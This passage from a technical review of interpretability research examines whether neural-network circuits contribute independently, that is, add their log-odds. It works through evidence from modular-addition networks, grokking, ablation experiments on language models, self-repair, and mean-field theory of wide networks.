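A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues found that early in training, each frequency in each neuron grows independently of the others. It grows faster if it is already large and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. As it grows, its phases also move closer to this relation, so a small initial advantage soon becomes a large one. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one whose phases start closest to this relation almost always comes to dominate.

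He and colleagues describe this as competition, but in their equations for early training, one frequency outgrows the rest without any frequency slowing another down. The memorising and generalising circuits described earlier are different, because one circuit's progress slows the other's growth.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, use the training data to explain why the frequencies grow independently. For a fixed a, the right answer is b moved a positions around the circle, so the relevant statistics of the data are cyclic shifts. A cyclic shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency. Because the largest terms of the gradient are built from these shifts, a wave of one frequency cannot make another grow. Wang and colleagues derive the frequencies from the task, whereas He and colleagues described the weights in terms of frequencies from the start.

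This separation is only approximate. The derivation assumes a complete set of correctly labelled questions and weights so small that the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability. Missing questions and wrong labels add errors that average to zero. The ReLU also mixes frequencies. In the experiments by He and colleagues, neurons that started with only frequency k picked up small amounts of 3k and 5k in their input weights. The push towards a multiple of k falls as the inverse square of that multiple, so the push towards 3k is on the order of one-ninth as strong as the push towards k.

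Weight decay then sets a threshold that neurons must pass to avoid shrinking towards zero. Wang and colleagues trained networks in which a tenth of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and failed completely on unseen questions. With a decay strength of 0.0005, it generalised and did not fit the wrong labels, and with 0.001 it could not learn. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew were dominated by one frequency.

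Theory can sometimes predict the order in which a network learns its frequencies. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) represented each number by a fixed pattern shifted around a circle, and trained the network to output the pattern for the sum. The network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. In their example, p was 20 and the pattern contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss falls in steps from 6.56 to 1.56, 0.31 and zero, and the trained network followed this sequence closely. Halving a frequency's strength makes the estimated wait before the network learns it about eight times longer.

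These steps clearly show separate contributions, but the network was trained on squared error, and each frequency removes a fixed amount of it. Vaintrob's independent circuits instead reduce cross-entropy by multiplying the odds. The theory also doesn't predict the order in which the network learns the frequencies when it gets the usual input, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number. That input contains every frequency in equal strength, so the order must come from the random starting weights.

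He et al. used the same account to explain grokking. They trained their network on three-quarters of the questions with strong weight decay and found three stages.

1. The network memorises the training questions while its weights grow. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats a + b and b + a alike. It gets the mirror images of training questions right and all other unseen questions wrong.
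2. The dominant frequency in each neuron continues to grow while weight decay removes the others. Test loss drops sharply, although the total size of the weights is still rising.
3. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

By the end of memorisation, the neurons already had dominant frequencies, mixed with smaller amounts of others. This is hard to reconcile with strictly separate memorising and generalising circuits. In this network, the same neurons memorised the answers and later generalised, after weight decay had removed their weaker frequencies. The two-table model may still be right about which solution weight decay favours.

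### Changing the number of frequencies

Vaintrob predicted that networks with different numbers of parallel circuits would have widely separated losses. To see how the number of frequencies affects the loss, He and colleagues built networks by hand instead of training them. Every network had 128 neurons of equal strength, so using more frequencies left fewer neurons for each.

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
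|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

The losses are widely separated, as Vaintrob predicted, but each extra frequency divides the loss by only about 27 on average, whereas his figures imply a factor of 100. The factor varies a lot. The second frequency divides the loss by 2.7, while going from four to eight frequencies, each extra one divides it by about 31 on average. The factor also depends on which frequencies the network has, and the average for eight is unreliable because a few bad combinations dominate it. A trained network with few frequencies could compensate with larger weights, so we could not infer the number of frequencies from its loss.

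In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, for which there are 15 frequencies. They then kept only the strongest frequencies in the input weights and counted how many the network needed to recover 95% of its full accuracy on unseen questions. It needed 6.7 on average after ordinary backpropagation with the Adam algorithm, and 9.3 after training with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the output towards the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its own activity.

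The sum of cosines instead predicts 100% accuracy with one frequency or fifteen, because with exact cosines any single frequency ranks the right answer first on every question. Only the confidence should change. In a second experiment, Sager and colleagues measured accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest frequencies. They compared ordinary training with a version of training that equalises the strength of the learning signal to each neuron in the first hidden layer.

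| Strongest frequencies kept or removed | Ordinary, kept | Ordinary, removed | Equalised, kept | Equalised, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 83% | 14% | 91% |
| 4 | 57% | 44% | 42% | 73% |
| 6 | 86% | 19% | 69% | 46% |
| 8 | 97% | 6% | 86% | 23% |
| 10 | 100% | 2% | 93% | 10% |

After ordinary training, the two strongest frequencies gave the right answer on only 23% of unseen questions. Two random frequencies averaged 10%, so the network does depend on particular frequencies.

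The simplest explanation is that the real logits contain much more than the cosines. In the ordinary networks, the best-fitting sum of cosines explained 57% of the variation in the logits, though that sum alone gave the correct answer to every unseen question. The other 43% differed considerably between networks with different starting weights, which suggests that it is mostly noise rather than a second algorithm that the networks share. If so, the network needs several frequencies to make the gap large enough to outweigh the noise.

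But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks trained with deep feedback control needed more frequencies even though the cosines fitted them much better, explaining 90% of the variation. The ablation itself may cause some of the errors. It filters the input weights, so the later layers receive signals that did not occur in training, and the ReLUs can mix the remaining frequencies. The accuracy figures also cannot replace the direct test described earlier, which compares changes in the logits.

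They do give some information about redundancy. If we add the accuracy with a set of frequencies kept to the accuracy with the same set removed, the total exceeds 100% by the share of questions that both halves of the network get right, minus the share that neither gets right. For ordinary training, the totals are between 101% and 106%. Vaintrob's additive picture, in which every question depends on its own circuit, would give about 100%, but so would any network where these two shares happened to be equal. For equalised training with four or six frequencies, the total is 115%, so at least 15% of questions could be answered using either of two separate sets of frequencies.

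The training method therefore affects how many parallel circuits a researcher will find and how many neurons carry them. By a measure based on the neurons' output weights, the network with ordinary training used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer, and the network with equalised training used 254, although both had learned the same kind of algorithm.

Vaintrob had earlier tried to isolate one frequency without specifying it in advance. *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, which describes his project with Nina Panickssery, reports a search that pushed the weights of a modular-addition network away from their trained values. Four frequencies were visible as circles in the first layer. All four survived a push of 10 units, but one broke at 15. This suggests one circuit can fail separately from the others, but it is a single illustration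 and does not include a measurement of how well the remaining circuits still worked.

### Are the frequencies independent?

The main objection to testing Vaintrob's model on modular addition is that one frequency already determines the answer. When p is prime, different sums have different angles at every frequency, so two forecasters who each know the exact angle at one frequency can both work out the sum, and with it the angle at every other frequency.

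Any one frequency is enough to determine the answer, so in the model's terms the best log-odds given that frequency are infinite. Conditional independence holds trivially, because the true answer fixes every angle and a fixed quantity cannot depend on anything. The addition rule is therefore not useful here. The network instead adds margin, the gap in logits between the right answer and its rivals. A single frequency of amplitude 1 gives the right answer a probability of only 9% when it could justify 100%, so it isn't calibrated. The earlier loss calculations, for circuits that are each right 99% of the time and err independently, therefore don't carry over to this task.

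If p is not prime, some frequencies give only part of the answer. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 3 gives the sum modulo 4, and frequency 4 gives the sum modulo 3. Together, the two remainders determine the hour, by the Chinese remainder theorem. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* summarises work by McCracken and colleagues, who found that networks trained on modular addition learn an approximate version of this method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on its clock, and the groups overlap at the right answer.

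Vaintrob claims that, under a suitable definition, the frequencies "actually should be viewed as giving independent information". He says a "random model" of the task would show this, but does not specify the model. There are at least two ways to introduce the randomness.

One approach is to assume that each circuit reads its angle with a random error. If the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(κ cos e), a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, then by Bayes' rule the evidence for candidate c is κ times the cosine of the angle between the reading and c. When the errors at different frequencies are independent, the right way to combine the evidence is to add the cosines, exactly as the network does. This would make the frequencies proper witnesses in Vaintrob's sense. But at least some of the errors in real networks are shared. In the analysis by He and colleagues, every frequency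 raises the scores of the same two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, so the false peaks remain half as high as the true one even with all the frequencies present, whereas independent errors would shrink relative to the signal.

The randomness could instead lie in which frequencies the network learns. A frequency chosen at random puts any given wrong candidate at a random place on the clock. If the network picks several frequencies independently, the gap between the right answer and that candidate is a sum of independent amounts, each averaging about 1. The chance that the gap stays small falls exponentially with the number of frequencies. There are only p − 1 wrong candidates to rule out, so the number of frequencies needed grows roughly as the logarithm of p, which agrees with the logarithmic efficiency that McCracken and colleagues report. This argument explains why a few frequencies are enough,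 and it fits the phrase "random model" well. However, the frequencies still don't provide independent evidence on any given question, because their angles determine one another.

Vaintrob wrote that standard probability bounds can prove that his random model is close to reality, but left the proof for a possible future post. *Logits, log-odds, and loss for parallel circuits* therefore only sketches the argument, and it is unclear whether a proof has appeared since. The theorems of He and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kunin and colleagues don't prove the claim, because they concern how frequencies develop during training, and two circuits can develop separately while carrying the same information.

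## Testing the model in vision and language models

Modular addition is a small task with a known solution. In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the circuits are or how many contribute to a given word. The way a transformer (the usual design for language models) assembles its output still lets researchers test whether two parts contribute separately.

### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word of its input, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads these lists, computes something with its attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds the results back. After n layers, the list at the last word is

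z = z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ + mₙ,

where z₀ represents the word itself, and each a and m is what one layer's attention heads and MLP added. The model then normalises z, which includes dividing it by a measure of its size, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

That last multiplication treats every term separately, so a researcher can calculate how much each head or MLP adds to the logit of a particular word, a technique called direct logit attribution. It would work just as well on a transformer with random weights, so the fact that the logits are a sum isn't evidence for the parallel-circuits model. That model also requires that each circuit would add the same amount if the others were missing, which may not hold because every layer's input includes the output of earlier layers.

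The normalisation also links parts that never read each other's output. Suppose two heads each write 20 units in favour of the right answer, and the normalisation divides everything by 10, so each head contributes 2 logits. Removing one head shrinks z, and the divisor might fall to 9. The other head then contributes 2.22 logits, so the total falls by 1.78 instead of 2.

### Removing two parts at once

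To test for independence, a researcher ablates circuit A alone, circuit B alone, and then both, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cat-and-dog network gives a photograph log-odds of 3.0 for cat. Ablating the ear circuit lowers this to 1.6, a drop of 1.4, and ablating the nose circuit lowers it to 2.0, a drop of 1.0. If the circuits are independent, ablating both should lower the log-odds by 2.4.

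| Log-odds without both | Joint drop | Joint drop minus 2.4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | The circuits contribute separately |
| 0.0 | 3.0 | +0.6 | Each circuit partly covers for the other |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | One circuit uses the other's output, or a later step needs both |

The comparison has to use logits. In the first row, the probability of cat starts at 95%. It falls by 12 percentage points without the ears and 7 without the nose, but by 31 without either. Measuring probabilities or accuracy would therefore show a large interaction between two circuits that don't interact.

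A result of zero doesn't show whether the circuits' evidence is independent. In the earlier example, two copies of one circuit, each with an output weight of one half, carry identical evidence. The result is still exactly zero, because removing either copy lowers the log-odds by 2.3 and removing both lowers them by 4.6. The test only detects whether the network computes the two contributions separately. The interaction term J depends on the features, and a researcher has to estimate it from data.

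### Image classifiers

Vaintrob's own examples from vision are the least documented, and he gave no measurements for them. He wrote that experiments that overwrite parts of a network suggest that simple convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, process clues to an animal's species from its nose and ears in parallel and independently. He added that he and Nina Panickssery had seen such decompositions in networks trained on the MNIST digits.

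The architecture could again produce part of the effect. Many convolutional networks end by averaging their features over all image positions and applying one layer of weights, so the contributions from different positions add up by design. The joint test would be easy to run on such a network. Without its results, the claim about noses and ears is only a plausible illustration.

### Recalling a fact

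The idea is much better documented in language models, though the main studies date from 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8b completes sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact and used direct logit attribution to find which parts of the model raised the correct answer's logit.

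The researchers found four mechanisms. Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and raise the logits of words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs mostly raise the same broad set of answers as the relation heads. The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation raise its logit. Excluding several components that lowered the correct answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18% of it, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs 30%.

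The high-scoring wrong answers fit this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third, so each runner-up matched one of the two sources. Subject heads also respond when their information is irrelevant to the prompt. One raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt was about his country.

To see how much each mechanism mattered, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits. These are the resulting losses for three kinds of fact:

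| Fact requested | Intact | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Main nutrient of a food | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Every mechanism helps, but its importance varies greatly with the question. The experiment can't reveal interactions, because it removes each part's contribution only from the final sum, after all the other parts have computed theirs. The researchers chose this method because ordinary ablation would have let later parts compensate for the removal.

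A different experiment does test independence. The researchers swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts that asked for the same kind of fact about different subjects. When the prompts asked which sport an athlete plays, the swap did not hurt performance on average, so those heads were not using information about the athlete. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so today's models may not work the same way.

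Chughtai and colleagues also use "additive" in a weaker sense than Vaintrob. In their toy example, a network decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a bias subtracts 1.5. The total is +0.5 for multiples of 6 and negative for all other numbers, so its sign always gives the right answer. But read as log-odds, +0.5 is a probability of only 62%, even though a number that is even and divisible by 3 is certain to be divisible by 6. The contributions are therefore not the log-odds that the evidence justifies.

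Their work also shows a limitation of the usual measure for the sentence about John and Mary, the difference between the two names' logits. If a circuit raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels out in this difference, even though the model needs the circuit to predict that a name comes next.

### Arithmetic by many rules

Language models use many more parallel contributions when they do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. In those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

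Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within some interval. In an automatic test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one such rule. Many of these neurons each raise the logit of the right answer, 158, by a small amount, and the paper calls this combination a "bag of heuristics".

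Removing every neuron that followed one type of rule cut accuracy on the questions to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than questions it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. An additive model predicts this, since the neurons' total contribution should matter more than their number.

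However, some of the rules don't work in parallel. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write information for later layers to use, rather than directly making any answer more likely. Nikankin and colleagues also measured most of their ablations by accuracy, so we can't tell from their results which contributions are independent and which interact.

Later work largely keeps the idea that several parts contribute, but describes those parts differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much like the clock algorithm for modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that such periodic features are only part of a more complicated mechanism. The accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding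 to their position on a circle of period 2.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle of period 10 gives 14, which is the same position as 4. The causal evidence comes from changing the activations along all the circles together, so it doesn't test whether each circle contributes separately. The circles carry overlapping information, because a number's position on the circle of period 10 determines its positions on the circles of periods 2 and 5.

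In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced two pathways in its model Claude that come closer to Vaintrob's picture. To add 36 and 59, one pathway combined approximate values to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Neither pathway determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's explanation of its own arithmetic in place of tracing or ablating its circuits.

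### Adding evidence from a prompt

The clearest numerical support for adding log-odds comes from whole models rather than their circuits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. They put up to 128 examples of an assistant answering like a particular character, such as a narcissist, in the prompt. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards that character. They then measured the probability the model gave to the character's answer to a new yes-or-no question.

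Their formula for the log-odds of that answer is

b + a m + γ N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of steering, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. In Bayesian terms, b is the prior, steering shifts the prior and the examples supply evidence. The formula has no term that depends on steering and examples together.

The formula predicts the turning point, which is the number of examples needed to make the character's answer more likely than not. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the turning point is 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 64 with m = −1. For the real model, predicted and observed turning points had a correlation of 0.97. Predicted and observed probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five characters.

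The evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the examples were independent, N of them would supply N times the evidence of one. With α at 0.5, going from 16 examples to 64 only doubles the evidence, as if later examples partly repeated earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues included this slowdown because earlier work had found it, and did not derive it from the theory.

Additivity also broke down under very strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. More importantly for Vaintrob's model, the two things that add up are interventions by the researchers, and nobody has shown that each one acts through its own circuit.

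### Pairs of neurons and layers

Some recent papers have run the joint test on parts of language models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of important neurons from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and measured each pair's interaction by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. Across prompts, these interactions correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with what the single-neuron effects had missed. The paper concludes that the interactions are noise and that adding single effects is a reasonable first approximation. But with only 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Large interactions could also cancel out when summed over many pairs.

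Interactions are clearer between larger parts of a network, such as MLPs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a range of years so that the second year is later than the first. Removing one early MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 24% more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891), so each MLP partly compensated for the loss of the other. For other pairs in the same small circuit, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, as expected if the later MLP uses the earlier one's output.

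The largest set of joint ablations comes from a model trained on data from single biological cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in groups of three and measured 5,000 effects on other features. Of these, 5.8% were additive and 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Logical gates that need several features at once would also produce joint effects smaller than the sum. If an output needs both A and B, removing either destroys it, and removing both does no further damage. The paper takes its result as evidence that the model contains no such gates, but that doesn't follow.

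### Self-repair

After an ablation, later parts of a model sometimes change what they do and restore some of the lost output. Researchers call this self-repair and first noticed it in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Without them, several heads that normally contribute little do part of the copying, and heads that normally make "Mary" less likely do so less strongly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair to two of these opposing heads.

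In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might make the network robust to damage. Yet most layers were only loosely connected, and ablating one affected only a few later layers. This loose connection supports the parallel-circuits model, because it suggests that many pairs of parts have little effect on each other.

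*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing one still changed the logits slightly. Part of this repair came from the normalisation step, which enlarges the remaining contributions, as in the example above.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) confirms self-repair and separates its causes. It compared the total contribution of a group of heads in the intact model with the drop in logits after removing them. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the drop was 0.97 logits smaller than that total. Increased contributions from other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this difference, and the rest came from normalisation and weaker opposition by other components. A smaller model, Pythia-410M, also compensated when the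 researchers stored the heads' weights at very low precision instead of removing them, so self-repair isn't only a response to removing heads.

Self-repair is a serious problem when ablating one part at a time. In GPT-2 small, researchers had already identified eight backup heads for the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the damage from removing each one from the intact model. A backup head outranked an ordinary head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. The figure rose to 94% when the paper ranked heads by how much more they mattered after the name movers were removed.

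*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that self-repair may come from opposition already present in the intact model, where some heads act as counterweights to others, rather than from a response to damage. Removing a head also removes what its counterweight was responding to. If this is right, some self-repair is compatible with additivity. Suppose two heads each write 2 logits and a counterweight always cancels half of what they write. Removing either head lowers the output by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the pair passes the joint test. The same pair would fail if a backup became active only when a head was missing.

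Counterweights make it harder to measure how much a circuit contributes. Direct logit attribution would assign 2 logits to each head in this example, although the output depends on it for only 1. The same paper cites a result by Oskin that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted word were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. Percentage shares like those for factual recall could therefore change greatly if they included the opposing components.

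### Steps that depend on each other

Addition also fails when the meaning of one piece of evidence depends on another. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) studied a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The paper found that the model treated "not" and "bad" as negative separately, but that "not bad" had a strong positive effect of its own. As with exclusive-or, no sum of separate contributions from the two words can produce this, so the model has to combine them first.

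Multi-step reasoning poses the same difficulty. Chughtai and colleagues mention the prompt "The largest church in the world is located in the city of". A person would first identify the church and then recall where it is. If a model does this with two circuits, the second needs the first one's output. Ablating either circuit would then remove their whole contribution, say 3 logits. Ablating both would also remove 3, although the separate effects add up to 6. But one circuit could instead raise the logits of words connected with famous churches while another raises those of city names, and the correct city might get the highest logit without the model first identifying the church. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this possibility and leave it for others to test.

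*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence that language models combine inputs in sequence. The paper studied tasks with three inputs, A, B and C, and isolated the part of the model's internal state that depends on a particular combination of them. Removing the part for A and B together reduced accuracy when done in earlier layers. Removing the part for all three reduced accuracy when done in later layers, almost to chance near the final layer. Removing the parts for B and C, or for C and A, had little or no effect. The order was the same in every model and subject tested. These results suggest that the models combine A with B first, and then combine the result with C.

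Such dependences vary widely in strength. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) predicted how strongly each component of a Pythia model feeds later ones, then hid that component's output from either the later attention heads or the later MLPs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the damage to the model's predictions ranged over four to five orders of magnitude. Later components therefore barely depend on many of the earlier ones, though a few are essential. The predicted strengths ranked the damage well within each layer, with correlations of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. A researcher could use scores like these to choose which parts to treat as parallel before running any joint ablations.

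### A lookup table of shallow circuits

A 2026 LessWrong post applies the idea of many simple parts to a whole language model, comparing it to a giant lookup table whose entries are circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow because a single pass through the model allows only a limited number of sequential steps. The circuits share neurons, so a model can hold very many of them. One circuit's output can also serve as another's input. Another shallow mechanism selects which circuits to use.

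The argument is meant to explain why language models can be so capable without pursuing goals relentlessly. Its author noticed that models often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a more complicated plan. If the argument is right, training could strengthen, weaken or delete bad circuits one by one. The author guessed, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters has fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them.

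This claim differs from Vaintrob's. In his model, every circuit contributes to every answer, whereas a lookup table uses only the relevant entries. The arithmetic results fall between the two, since each question activates many rules but not all. Nikankin and colleagues reject the idea that the models simply memorise arithmetic.

Several readers accepted the description but not the conclusions. One pointed out that a single logic gate is the shallowest possible circuit, yet enough gates together can carry out any computation. We can therefore infer little about what the whole can do from the simplicity of its parts. Checking each circuit separately would also not guarantee good behaviour when circuits combine in ways that training never covered.

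Another reader thought the argument greatly overestimated how many circuits could share a network. They thought the main limit was how many circuits fit into the weights rather than how much information fits into the neurons. They also expected circuits to be much shorter than a full pass, with each circuit's output determining which one runs next, and thought a large enough system of this kind could pursue goals very effectively. The results on three-input tasks support the idea that circuits run in sequence, since those models combined inputs at successive depths within one pass.

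There was also a dispute about memory. The argument assumes that each word the model writes carries only about ten bits to the next step, but a transformer can also read the internal states it computed at earlier words, which hold far more information. The author admitted that written chains of reasoning, which allow much longer sequences of steps, complicate the argument, but had not worked out by how much.

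## Models with many parts: neurons or weights treated as a gas

When a network has two or five circuits for a task, researchers can follow each one separately. A wide layer, however, may contain thousands of neurons, and no single one matters much. In the modular-addition network with 512 neurons, for instance, about 47 neurons shared each frequency, and the errors that depended on their phases cancelled in the sum. For a population like this, a theorist can describe how the parts are distributed instead of tracking each one.

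Treating neurons or weights as a gas works better when there are more of them. If N parts vary independently, their average typically differs from its expected value by 1/√N of a single part's standard deviation. That is 45% for five circuits, 2% for 2,048 neurons, and about one part in 10¹¹ for the molecules in a litre of air. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, yet it describes finite amounts of gas accurately. Theorists study infinitely wide networks hoping that the results will also describe finite ones.

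The "particles" differ from one model to another, and so does the sense in which they are independent.

| Model | Parts | Are the parts independent? | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel circuits | A few circuits | Yes, once the answer is known | Log-odds, loss and the effects of ablation |
| Mean-field model | The neurons of a wide layer | Yes, once their shared background is known | How the neurons' weights are distributed |
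| Ideal gas of weights | Single weights | No | The size and spread of the weights during training |

### Infinitely many random neurons

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + a_N h_N(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i to the input x, and aᵢ is its output weight. Before training, all the weights are random and independent. If each output weight has a typical size of 1/√N, the sum neither vanishes nor explodes as N grows. By the central limit theorem, its value across many random networks then follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Radford Neal published this result in 1996. The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian too, so a theorist only needs to know how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. Mathematicians call a random function of this kind a Gaussian process.

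Neal's result concerns untrained networks. When later researchers trained very wide networks with this scaling, they found that the hidden neurons hardly changed. With 10,000 neurons, each output weight is about 0.01. If every neuron changes its response by only 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The network can therefore fit its data while each neuron stays almost as it began, which is the lazy training that Kumar and colleagues used to explain grokking.

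Under mean-field scaling, the output weights are about 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, each weight is about 0.0001, so every neuron has to change its response by about 1 to move the output by 1. This change stays large however wide the network is, so the neurons have to learn features. The untrained network's output is close to zero, because 10,000 random contributions of about 0.0001 add up to about 0.01.

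Finite networks show both kinds of behaviour. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a student network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a teacher network with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 30, the student's weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons.

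The choice of scaling also affects how much data a network needs. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated the amount for lazy training on addition modulo a prime p. A lazy network has no bias toward the combinations of frequencies the task requires over the roughly p² other possible combinations. It therefore needs on the order of p² examples, about as many as the entire addition table contains.

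*Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026) explains a more general result that Vaintrob proved with Kaarel Hänni. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the trained network is drawn at random from all possible settings of the weights, and settings that fit the data with a small norm are the most likely. An infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling can learn a task from a moderate number of examples if and only if a network of moderate width can. Here "moderate" means growing as a fixed power of the number of inputs. With lazy scaling, an infinitely wide network needs exponentially many examples to learn some of these tasks.

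Part of the proof converts networks between widths. Replacing every hidden neuron with k copies and dividing each weight between two hidden layers by k widens a network without changing its neurons' responses, because each copy receives k signals, each 1/k as strong as before. The sum of these weights' squares is also unchanged, because each weight now has k² copies, each with 1/k² of the original square. A very wide network can be made narrower by keeping a random sample of its neurons, and if the sample is large enough, the output stays close to the original. This shows only that good networks with small norms exist at both widths. Vaintrob and Hänni needed further arguments to show that learning would find them.

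### The self-consistency loop

In a mean-field model, each part responds only to the average of all the others, not to each one individually. Their responses must in turn produce that same average.

The Ising magnet is the simplest example. In its mean-field version, each particle responds to the average direction m of the whole magnet, where m is 1 if every particle points up and 0 if half point each way. At temperature T, particles that feel an average of m will themselves have an average direction of tanh(mT_c/T), where T_c is the critical temperature and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. These two averages must agree, so

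m = tanh(mT_c/T).

At half the critical temperature, a guess of m = 0.5 produces an average of 0.76. Putting each result back in gives 0.91, then 0.95, and the numbers settle at 0.96, where about 98% of the particles point up. Above the critical temperature, the only solution is m = 0, so the magnet has no magnetisation.

In a neural network the background is a whole function instead of a single number, but the procedure is similar.

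1. Guess how the neurons' weights are distributed.
2. Calculate what a layer of such neurons would compute, and what error the network would still make on each input.
3. Calculate how the weights of a single neuron would be distributed if it trained against that background.
4. If the result differs from the guess, use it as the new guess and repeat.

The procedure assumes that the background is the combined effect of the neurons, which is true by construction. It also assumes that the background determines the distribution of each neuron's weights, regardless of what any other particular neuron does. This is plausible in a wide layer, where removing one neuron hardly changes the output.

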